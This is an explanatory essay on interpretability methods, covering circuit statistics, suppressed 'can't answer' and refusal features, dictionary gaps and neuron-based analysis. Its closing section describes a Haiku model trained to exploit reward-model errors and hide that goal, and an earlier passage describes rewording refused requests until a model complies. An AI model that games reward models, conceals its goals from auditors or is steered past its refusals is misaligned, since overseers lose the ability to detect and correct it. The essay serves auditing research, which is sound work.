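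For language models, the prompts are nearly all there is to sample, because the same model run twice on the same prompt gives the same activations. But prompts from one template are not independent samples of language. Suppose a researcher measures how strongly a circuit affects the answer. The average effect varies from template to template with a variance of 0.04, and the effect on single prompts varies within each template with a variance of 0.16. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the researcher's average and the true average over all templates, is then

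standard error = √(0.04 ÷ number of templates + 0.16 ÷ total number of prompts)

| Templates | Prompts from each | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.06 |

A hundred prompts from one template give a less accurate estimate than twenty prompts that each use a different template, and collecting 10,000 from that one template doesn't help. Treating the hundred prompts as independent gives an error of √(0.16 ÷ 100), or 0.04, but the real error is five times as large.

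With 15 templates, as in the original study, these variances would keep the error above 0.05 however many names the researchers tried. Even this limit assumes that the templates are a random sample of the sentences of interest. Wang and colleagues wrote all of theirs to the same plan, in which the person named twice gives something to the person named once, and no formula can correct for the kinds of sentence they left out.

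Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied this approach to the search for circuits. They measured the exact effect of individual connections in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. A connection's effect on a single prompt typically differed from its average effect by about half that average. With the fast estimates that most search programs use, the difference was often larger than the average itself.

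They then used the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. They drew a new set of prompts at random from an existing set of the same size, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. Then they searched for the circuit again. They did this 100 times. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks, including the indirect object task. At that rate, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72.

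Oddly, the circuits were more stable when the researchers paraphrased the prompts (0.80) or generated new ones of the same kind (0.79) than when they bootstrapped the prompts. This may be partly because a bootstrap set contains many repeats, which leaves fewer different prompts to average over. The paraphrasing result omits one of the three tasks, but it is some evidence that rewording the prompts changes the circuits less than a small sample does.

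Changing the search settings could alter the circuit more. In one small Llama model, two circuits for choosing a later year each disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of prompts. One had 28 connections and the other 10, and they shared only three. Similar comparisons for the indirect object task in that model are less alarming than they look, because those circuits were poor explanations to begin with. They had at most twelve connections and gave a different answer from the model on about 70 percent of prompts or more.

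Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report the bootstrap overlap with every circuit and treat 0.8 as a tentative minimum. They acknowledge that their measure counts trivial and vital connections equally, so the vital ones could be stable while others change. The instability also doesn't prove a lack of identifiability, because better estimates or more prompts might reduce it. A bootstrap can only resample the prompts already collected, so a circuit found with a single template could easily meet the minimum and still fail on another template.

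### When a few cases are enough

Philip Smith and Daniel Little made a respectable case for small samples in psychology in 2018. They pointed to research on vision and other basic abilities, where researchers often test a handful of people thousands of times each. Each person is then a complete experiment, and the next person is a replication. The average of a large group can hide differences between its members, as Caramazza argued about patients.

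Wang and colleagues defend their work similarly. They compare GPT-2 small and its one task to model organisms such as the fruit fly, which biologists study closely because much of what they learn applies to other species. Research since 2022 partly supports the comparison. In this one case, Wang and colleagues found backup heads, heads that lower the score of the right answer, and a division of labour between detecting a repeat and copying a name. Researchers have since found close relatives of these elsewhere. A survey of a thousand prompts without detailed tracing would probably have missed them.

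The argument works when the question is whether a mechanism exists or how it operates, and when researchers can measure each case precisely enough to detect it. It also works for general claims if the cases differ very little. In the calculation above, if the variance between templates were zero, a hundred prompts from one template would give an error of 0.04, and extra templates would add nothing. But researchers have to try several templates to find out whether the variance is small. As *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* puts it, "neither reuse nor failure should be presumed" in a new setting. The evidence from Rai and colleagues suggests that the variance is small for repeated sequences, but it is not small for indirect objects, so a few templates can't support a claim about the whole task.

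A few well-chosen cases can still rule some things out. If a mechanism operated in only half of all templates, the chance of finding it in all five randomly chosen templates would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. Five successes are therefore decent evidence that the mechanism is common, but poor evidence that it is universal, because a mechanism that fails in one template out of ten would still pass all five tests 59 percent of the time. A researcher would need about 300 templates to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that affects one template in a hundred.

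## Features that matter because they are inactive: when a model declines to answer

The circuits described so far consist of active parts, but a model can also give an answer because a feature that would have prevented it stayed inactive. Anthropic's researchers found a clear case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where such features help determine whether the model answers a question or says that it can't.

### A default that familiar names switch off

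The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, Haiku apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. Haiku learned to decline such questions late in its training. A language model first learns to continue text, and a text that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" nearly always names a sport next. When the researchers gave Haiku those words outside a dialogue, it continued with "Pickleball".

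In the attribution graph for the Batkin question, features related to sport push Haiku towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features push it more strongly towards an apology. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in assistant dialogues generally, and from "unfamiliar name" features, which respond to the pieces of Batkin's name and to first names in general. None of this input requires any information about Batkin. Declining therefore seems to be the default, and Haiku answers only if something turns the default off.

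When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, the features for him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features and leave them off or only weakly active.

Familiarity can also mislead the model. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic, it declined. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, but the "known answer" features were off for Batson. These features apparently respond to a familiar name even when Haiku can't supply the fact requested.

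The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly:

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Activate "known answer" features | Haiku names an apparently random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan | Inhibit "known answer" features | Haiku sometimes answers "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Activate "unfamiliar name" features | Not enough to make Haiku decline |
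| Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Haiku makes up an answer |
| Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known" features | Haiku eventually declines |

Four of the five results fit the account. The third suggests that the graph is missing something, perhaps other inputs that keep the default off for a name as famous as Jordan's. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, as in the Dallas experiment, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

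### Testing many names

Five interventions on four names can show that such a mechanism exists, but not how general it is. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in smaller models, using lists of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature in a sparse autoencoder, they then calculated

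score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

The researchers scored each feature in each of four categories by subtracting the share of known names on which it was active from the share of unknown ones. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the categories. A feature active on 80 percent of unknown players and 10 percent of known ones scores 0.7 for players, but if it scores only 0.2 for cities, its overall score is at most 0.2. The best "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on both the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and a nonexistent film, "20 Angry Men". Reversing the subtraction gave features for known names.

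With so many features to choose from, some would score well by luck, as in the salmon's brain. The researchers therefore also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, and the "known" features less often.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions, and preventing the model from using that feature's direction made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The interventions were very strong, about twice the usual size of the whole residual stream.

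Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" feature triggers an apology and also reduces how much later attention heads, which normally retrieve facts about the name, attend to it. An ordinary attribution graph would also miss this effect, because it takes the attention patterns as given.

### Why the graph has no node for the feature

A small calculation shows how an inactive feature can explain an answer. Suppose the dialogue format adds 2 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, a known name subtracts 3, and the feature's threshold is 0.5:

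| Question about | From the dialogue | From the known name | Total | "Can't answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | +2 | 0 | 2 | on |
| Jordan | +2 | −3 | −1 | off |

On the Jordan question, the total is below the threshold, so the feature's activation is zero. The graph shows only active features, so it omits this one and almost all of the other 30 million features in Haiku's dictionary. A researcher can see how "Michael Jordan" leads to "basketball", but not why Haiku named a sport instead of declining to answer.

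The graph can't show the arrow worth −3 because the arrow's target has no node. Unless the known-name feature, which did the suppressing, affects the answer in some other way, pruning will treat it as unimportant and remove it too.

Graphs can show inhibition when the target has a node, as likely next words do. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in their 18-layer model, features related to basketball had positive arrows to the word "basketball" and negative ones to "football". *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in models that generate images, also reports features whose negative connections suppress a competing concept. To switch from one concept to the other, the researchers had to change both the concept that was present and the features suppressing the alternative.

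In the joint report by several laboratories, Lindsey and colleagues list the general problem as unsolved. A graph shows why a model did one thing but not why it didn't do another, and researchers still need a way to identify which suppressive connections mattered.

### Three ways to look for it

The most direct remedy is to add a suspected feature to the graph by hand. Its input is a sum, like any other feature's, so the calculation is no harder. But researchers have to suspect the feature first, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that this detracts somewhat from one of the method's main benefits, the ability to explore a model without a hypothesis.

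Anthropic's researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts. They kept only features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. Each token has an average of 235 active features, so a pair has at most about 470 candidates at any one position. A researcher can then look up what suppressed a candidate on the prompt where it was inactive.

The choice of pair is a hypothesis about what matters. Jordan and Batkin differ in fame, but "Batkin" is also a rarer string of letters, and a feature for rare strings would show up in the same comparison. Using many names, as Ferrando and colleagues did, reduces this problem. A comparison also misses any feature that both prompts suppress. If the researchers had paired Michael Jordan with LeBron James, the "can't answer" feature in the small calculation would have been at −1 both times, so they would have had no reason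 to notice it.

A third suggestion, which needs no pairs, is to ablate active features one at a time and look for inactive features that switch on. In the calculation above, ablating the known-name feature raises the total from −1 to 2, so the inactive feature switches on and the search finds it. A 20-token prompt would require about 20 × 235 = 4,700 ablations, with millions of features to check after each. Researchers would also have to test which of the features that switched on affected the answer, since some would not.

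This search can fail if the suppression is redundant. Suppose two known-name features each subtract 2. The total is then 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, and removing either one leaves it at 0, still below the threshold. Ablating every pair of active features would find the feature, but 4,700 active features make about 11 million pairs.

### When thousands of features do the suppressing

Suppression in real models can be spread much more thinly than that. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a default "No" in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers added the direction for a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model said yes in about 39 percent of these trials, and never when they had injected nothing.

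Features that promote "No" are normally active, and an injection tends to suppress them. The model's "Yes" depended on this suppression. When the researchers reset the 200 features that most strongly promoted "No" to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Doing the same with the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" made no meaningful difference, so a search limited to features that favoured the model's answer would have missed the ones it depended on.

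Hundreds of thousands of weaker features appear to suppress the main "No" feature. Ablating the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly, while ablating all of them roughly doubled the "No" feature's activity. Searching for features that a single ablation would activate would not work here. For example, if 1,000 features each subtract 0.003 from a total of 2, the result is −1, and removing any one of them raises it only to −0.997.

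The question had two obvious answers, so the researchers found the "No" features by looking for whatever promoted the answer the model didn't give. Most prompts have many alternatives, and a researcher would have to choose which to investigate.

### Why co-occurrence hides inhibition

Global weights, the connections that don't depend on the prompt, don't fully avoid the problem. They include negative links between features that are never active together, but adjusting the weights for co-occurrence to remove interference also removes the most effective inhibition.

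For example, suppose a known-name feature has a weight of −3 to a "can't answer" feature. On 50 of 100 questions the name is known, and the known-name feature has an activation of 1. On the other 50, "can't answer" has an activation of 2. The two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero. Now suppose the suppression works badly and leaves "can't answer" at 1 on 25 of the questions with known names. The average product of the two activations is 0.25 and the average for "can't answer" is 1.25, which gives

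adjusted weight = −3 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = −0.6

With the adjusted weights, the unreliable suppressor looks more important than the perfect one, whose weight is zero. A meaningless negative weight between a feature for cheese and one for tax law would also be adjusted to zero if the two were never active together. To tell this apart from perfect suppression, a researcher needs to know whether the inactive feature would have been active without the inhibition.

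### Searching automatically

A method from October 2026 tries to estimate this. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for features that help models refuse harmful requests and that other features can suppress. They ranked them by

score = drive × suppression × importance

Drive measures how strongly the residual stream pushes the feature to activate, and suppression is the total negative input from active features. Importance is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the researchers ablate the feature.

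In Qwen3-8B, a model with about 5.9 million transcoder features, the search took under a minute to narrow the 35,831 features active on at least one prompt to 50 candidates. Ablating 42 of those changed at least one refusal. When the researchers reworded refused requests until the model complied, the features with the highest scores tended to become less active as their suppression rose. Among the three models trained to follow instructions, the largest fall was 80 percent, in a smaller Qwen model. Directly strengthening the suppressors lowered the features' activity by up to 42 percent on average, compared with 6 percent for strengthening random features.

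This is good evidence that suppression matters to refusals, but the score has flaws. Swain and Dutta multiply drive by suppression, each measured relative to the average feature, so a feature far below average on both gets a high positive number, as does one far above average on both. Their measure of drive also uses the whole residual stream, which already contains the suppressors' output. For the "can't answer" feature in the small calculation, it would give −1 on the Jordan question, not the 2 that the feature would have received without the known name. They count a feature as suppressed on a prompt only if its drive is positive, so they wouldn't count this one as suppressed on that question. It could still rank highly, because the ranking averages over many prompts and the feature may be active on some of them.

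The results also varied between models. In Gemma 2 2B, suppression rose for all ten features tested, but only three became less active on the reworded prompts. Restoring a single feature rarely brought a refusal back, which suggests that refusal depends on several features together.

The method also doesn't remove the need for a hypothesis. Swain and Dutta began with about 86,000 prompts that another language model had sorted into harmless requests, refusals and harmful requests that the model carried out. Their filter selects features that are more active on refusals than on harmless requests. Because it works by comparing prompts, even on this very large scale, it can't find a feature that stays inactive on all of them.

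### Inhibition in a brain scan

Comparing Jordan with Batkin is like subtracting the brain's response to non-words from its response to sentences in a scanner. Both comparisons miss whatever is the same in the two conditions. But once interpretability researchers have found a feature that differs, they can check whether each of its inputs is positive or negative, and so tell whether something suppressed the feature or nothing activated it, which a neuroscientist can't do with only a scan.

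*The fuzzy brain*, a paper on mapping the cortex, cites Logothetis's 2008 argument that the oxygen level alone doesn't show whether the circuits in a patch of cortex are mainly excitatory, mainly inhibitory or balanced. Inhibition also uses energy, though usually less than excitation, so the signal can rise when both increase together. *Acute psilocin increased cortical activity in rat* reports that the signal can also rise when reduced inhibition lets a region become more active.

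A falling signal is no easier to interpret. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* cites substantial evidence linking decreases in BOLD, the blood-oxygen signal, to inhibition, but also suggestions that very large increases in activity, such as those in a seizure, can cause them. The scanner still records a region that inhibition has silenced, but it doesn't show the inhibition itself. An attribution graph has almost the opposite weakness, because it shows the sign of every arrow but leaves out the silenced feature.

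Neuroscientists can learn more by combining scans with lesions. *Functional MRI reveals subcortical auditory push–pull interactions requiring intercollicular integrity* combined them in rats and found opposing signal changes along the hearing pathway. These changes originated in the inferior colliculus, a hearing centre in the midbrain, and closely resembled the interplay of excitation and inhibition that others had recorded with electrodes. The researchers find the resemblance compelling but aren't certain that the two are the same.

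## Concepts that the tools do not contain

Haiku's dictionary contained the "can't answer" feature, so researchers could find it by changing the question. If the dictionary had never learned the feature, they would have found nothing, just as they would if the model lacked the concept. Researchers need evidence from a second source to tell these cases apart.

### What the scanner missed

Neuroscientists could also study macaque monkeys, whose brains have several well-mapped patches that respond to faces. In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (2015), Dubois, de Berker and Tsao studied these patches with electrodes and a scanner. The monkeys looked at pictures of five men, each from five angles, and the researchers tried to decode the angle and the man's identity from the activity.

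The researchers could recover the angle of a face from both the electrode recordings and the scans, in every face patch. They couldn't recover the face's identity from the scans, although the electrodes showed that cells in the patches towards the front of the brain carried it very strongly. The contrast was most striking in a patch called AL, where the cells encode both. A researcher with only a scanner might have concluded that AL encodes which way a face is turned but not whose it is.

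Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to how the cells are arranged. Cells that prefer the same angle tend to be close together, while cells that prefer the same man are scattered. Suppose a voxel contains 20,000 cells, and each responds to one of the five men at random. About 4,000 cells will respond to each man. The typical chance variation in that number is

√(20,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 57 cells

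or about 1.4 percent of 4,000. The voxel's signal is therefore almost the same whichever man the monkey sees. If most of the cells in a voxel preferred left profiles, its signal would clearly rise for a left profile.

The science blogger Neuroskeptic reports in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* that the researchers recorded cells in four monkeys and scanned five, but only one monkey had both. Still, the electrode recordings leave little doubt that these patches carry information about identity.

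Recordings of a language model don't have the blur of brain imaging, because every activation is exact. Researchers lose information later, when they translate the activations into features, but they still have the original numbers and can search them again with another tool. A probe trained on labelled examples can often detect a concept better than any feature in the dictionary, though someone has to think of the concept before training the probe.

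### Boroughs and rhymes

A model's answers can also reveal a gap in the dictionary. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary they found features for only about 60 percent of the 32 boroughs, so about 13 were missing.

The test was fairly strict. For each concept, the researchers gave Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions specifically identified that concept. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" didn't count, but "especially Richard Feynman" barely did. A borough feature would have seemed to be missing if it came sixth or had a poor description.

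A combination of features can also represent a concept that has no feature of its own. The researchers point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Sonnet might represent some boroughs in a similar way. The 60 percent therefore measures only how many boroughs have a recognisable feature of their own, not all the information the dictionary contains about them.

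Haiku's poems alone can't show whether it chooses a rhyme before writing the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Haiku had begun the second line, features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for both words and switched on a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the second line's likely last word, but only when they did it at the line break.

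Such features appeared in only about half the poems, which leaves open how often Haiku plans. If we ignore false detections, then

share of poems with a visible plan = share planned × share of planned words that have a feature

If every planned word has a feature, Haiku planned about half the poems. If only 60 percent of planned words have one, it planned 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83 percent, and if only half do, it planned all of them. Nobody knows the true coverage for rhyming words, and the borough figure comes from a different model and dictionary, so Haiku could have planned anywhere from 50 to 100 percent of the poems.

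One way to narrow this down would be to take two poems with the same rhyming sound and copy the model's entire activity at the line break from one to the other, including whatever the transcoder fails to capture. If the last word then changed from "rabbit" to "habit", that activity must have carried more than the sound, even if no feature showed it.

### Why rare concepts go missing

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training uses them where they reduce the average error most. If a concept occurs once in 1,000 tokens and a feature for it reduces the error by 1 unit each time, the average error falls by 0.001 units per token. A feature for a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have to reduce the error by 10,000 units each time to have the same effect.

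Anthropic's researchers measured this effect using the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category. They found features for almost all the elements that came up often in the text, but not for those that were mentioned rarely. Three dictionaries of different sizes followed roughly the same rule:

frequency at which a concept has an even chance of its own feature ≈ 1 ÷ number of features in use

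The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but only about 12 million were in use. A concept that occurred about once in 12 million tokens was therefore as likely as not to have a feature. The researchers estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features in use. If each feature needs a certain number of examples to form, the training text would have to grow in proportion.

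Some of the extra features in larger dictionaries also divide up common concepts. San Francisco had one feature in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. But the larger two also had features for earthquakes, a concept missing from the smallest.

The autoencoder and Sonnet were trained on similar mixtures of text, so the researchers couldn't tell which one's training explained the missing concepts. Sonnet may represent rare elements only faintly, in which case the gaps in the dictionary partly reflect a weakness in the model. But if the gaps depend on how often a concept appeared in the autoencoder's training data, researchers could fill them by training a new dictionary on text about the subject they care about. Sonnet could name all the boroughs, including those missing from the dictionary, which suggests that the autoencoder is at least partly responsible.

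### Holes in general features

Common concepts can go missing too, for a different reason. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for U.S. cities and separate features for New York and Los Angeles. When the text mentions New York, we'd expect both the general and the specific feature to be active. But the penalty for active features makes it cheaper if the New York feature also supplies the information that New York is a U.S. city. The general feature can then stay off:

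| City in the text | Active features we'd expect | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|
| Boise | U.S. city | U.S. city |
| New York | U.S. city, New York | New York |
| Los Angeles | U.S. city, Los Angeles | Los Angeles |

Both solutions can reproduce the model's activity equally well, but over the three texts the first uses five active features and the second uses three. In the second, the general feature stands for "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific features have absorbed cases that the general one would otherwise cover.

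A researcher who labels the feature from passages where it is active will probably still call it "U.S. cities", because they will read about Boise and Tulsa and have no reason to notice that New York never comes up. Anyone who then uses the feature to check whether a text is about a U.S. city will miss texts about the two cities that people write about most. The model still represents New York as a U.S. city in the usual way, and only the dictionary's feature is off. The "can't answer" feature, by contrast, was off because other features suppressed it.

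To find the hole, researchers need to start with texts about U.S. cities and count how often the feature is active. Anthropic's researchers struggled to do this rigorously on a large scale, because an unbiased set of texts about a concept is hard to generate. They did make a basic check of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, using the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it was the most active feature every time. That is reassuring about this feature, but it is limited evidence about features for concepts as general as deception or danger.

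A larger dictionary should help with rare concepts, but it may make absorption worse, because each new feature for a particular city is another possible exception to the general city feature.

### What an error node measures

In an attribution graph, whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into the error nodes. Suppose an MLP's true output at one position is (3, 4) and the transcoder gives (3, 3). The error is (0, 1). By squared size, it makes up

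(0² + 1²) ÷ (3² + 4²) = 1 ÷ 25 = 4 percent

of the output. Researchers know this error exactly, and the graph shows how strongly it pushes the answer. Lindsey and colleagues value error nodes for this reason, as a measure of how incomplete an explanation is.

But the numbers (0, 1) don't show what they represent. They could reflect a missing concept, several missing concepts that partly cancel, or a feature that is in the dictionary but activated too weakly. The graph also can't show where the error came from, because error nodes have no incoming arrows, as Ameisen and colleagues note.

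A user might scramble the letters of a harmful request, and the model might refuse anyway. If the transcoder has few features for scrambled text, nearly all the nodes over those words will be error nodes. Researchers will see that something at those words led to the refusal, but they won't be able to tell whether the model worked out what the request meant or just reacted to the strange spelling. The difference matters for predicting how the model would respond to a request disguised more cleverly.

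The average error is even less informative about missing concepts. If a concept comes up once in 10 million tokens, the dictionary could lack it entirely and the average would hardly change. The Haiku transcoder's reconstruction error of 21.7 percent therefore doesn't measure the share of Haiku's concepts that are missing.

### Going back to neurons

One way to avoid these gaps is to do without a dictionary. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons contribute:

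MLP output = Σ (activation of neuron × that neuron's output direction)

Interpretability researchers stopped using neurons as their unit of analysis because most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In late 2026, several researchers argued that abandoning neurons had been a mistake. An analysis based on neurons leaves no remainder and so has no error node, although attention still needs a separate explanation.

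The broadest argument came in October from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, whose *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to find. In 2019 he and Chris Olah studied an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published example.

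He also retrained the network, InceptionV1, with later improvements in design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version, which had the same size and training data. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

For language models, his evidence is more preliminary. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of these have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. He acknowledges that the new figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example,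 is also weakly active on other voyages and steam engines.

These figures are hard to reconcile with what Anthropic found in Sonnet in 2024. In a random sample, neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than features. For 82 percent of the features in one dictionary, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. The low correlations don't contradict Cammarata, since a feature could combine many neurons that are each interpretable, but the result from the random sample does, unless the researchers judged the neurons by the wrong evidence.

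Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that this is what happened. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John the Evangelist. The neuron adds "John" to the output, which connects two subjects that otherwise seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

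They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to it. So even if no neuron represents a particular borough, researchers might be able to work out how the model represents it. They would still have to identify the right combination of neurons, which a complete list of neurons doesn't provide.

### How much the descriptions leave out

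In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Cammarata's case in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer's neurons form groups called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations on each run, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent.

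They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy against random text. The judge also used them to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Finally, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

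The third result is impressive, but the first test is easy. As with the unit that seemed to detect arithmetic, the result depends on how rare the activity is. If a neuron is active in only one passage in 1,000, a judge that is right 95 percent of the time will be wrong about 98 percent of the passages it marks as active. Random text also rarely resembles the neuron's subject, so a description as vague as "American states" could pass the test for a neuron that is active only on Colorado.

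Researchers can observe a neuron directly and still misunderstand it. A commonly used type of automated method produced a description of the "John" neuron that doesn't mention John. Cammarata found a similar problem with the *Titanic* neuron, which seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool analyzed only the preceding words. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description for a neuron with several roles tends to be too vague to capture any of them.

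Using neurons therefore moves part of the gap from finding the units to describing them. Describing dictionary features is also a problem, as Anthropic's researchers discovered when they mislabelled the addition features, so neurons remove one source of error without adding a new kind. But an explanation that uses only the neurons' strong activations leaves things out again. The 2.9 percent rise is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide the loss of a rare concept, just as a transcoder's average error can.

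The number of descriptions is another difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than the same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The Haiku transcoder averaged 235 active features per token. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and the transcoder reproduces its model much less accurately, but it suggests how many more descriptions there would be to read for neurons than for features.

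According to the same post, the 7.8 percent figure for the Qwen model leaves out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because each expert received tokens that were already similar. The author hasn't yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire used.

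Another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts the Goodfire results depend on, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This seems the most important test still to do. On the scrambled request, a transcoder's error nodes would at least show researchers that they were missing something. Neurons would not, because each would keep its description from ordinary text whether or not that description fitted what the neuron was doing there. Researchers would need a separate check, such as simulating the neurons from their descriptions on that prompt and measuring how much the model's output changed.

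There is some evidence that neurons are useful despite these problems. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages. They usually did not do as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples, so classifiers still have the advantage when researchers know what they are looking for.

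Anthropic's interpretability team built the dictionaries for Sonnet and Haiku. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that for years the team mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved in a particular incident. Such an investigation can succeed with an incomplete dictionary, as long as the dictionary contains the concepts that mattered.

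## Safety audits that find nothing

Before a company releases a language model, its researchers may audit it for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. If they find nothing, the model may be safe, or their tools may have missed a problem. To judge which is more likely, they need to know how often the tools detect a problem when there is one.

### A model with a planted goal

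Researchers at Anthropic deliberately gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden goal of exploiting mistakes made by reward models. These are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. A chatbot learns to get high scores from them, so it could also learn to exploit their mistakes. The researchers made up 52 such mistakes, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They trained Haiku on fake documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly discovered them, then trained it to exploit 47 of them in its answers and to hide that it was doing so.

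The model also began to exploit mistakes outside those 47. One was a supposed preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem. Nobody had trained the model to write such verses, but when asked for a one-line poem, it added one about 85 percent of the time. It seems to have learned the individual habits and also a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this goal with a transcoder of 10 million features and found a feature for the fictional study. In ordinary text, the feature was active almost only when the text mentioned the study or the mistakes it described. They also wrote 100 short questions and statements in the format of a dialogue with an assistant, and the feature was active in all of them. Without the dialogue format, the feature was active in only one of them, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. The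 model apparently represented the study whenever it was acting as an assistant, whatever the subject.

The feature also affected what the model did. Inhibiting it and a few related features lowered the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent. After listing law schools, the model nearly always added irrelevant advice to vote or call emergency services, and the same intervention reduced this to 6 percent of answers. But when the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, ordinary cooking features had most of the influence. Training had apparently also taught the model to mention chocolate in a way that depended much less on the hidden goal.

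A planted goal shows whether a tool can find something that is there, whereas the random-network controls showed whether it reports things that aren't. Laboratories likewise try out a virus test on samples known to contain the virus, because a test that always came back negative would look perfect if they tried it only on healthy people. This goal is also hard to discover by other means. Anthropic reports that attempts to expose the goal in a later replica of the model through its answers alone failed.

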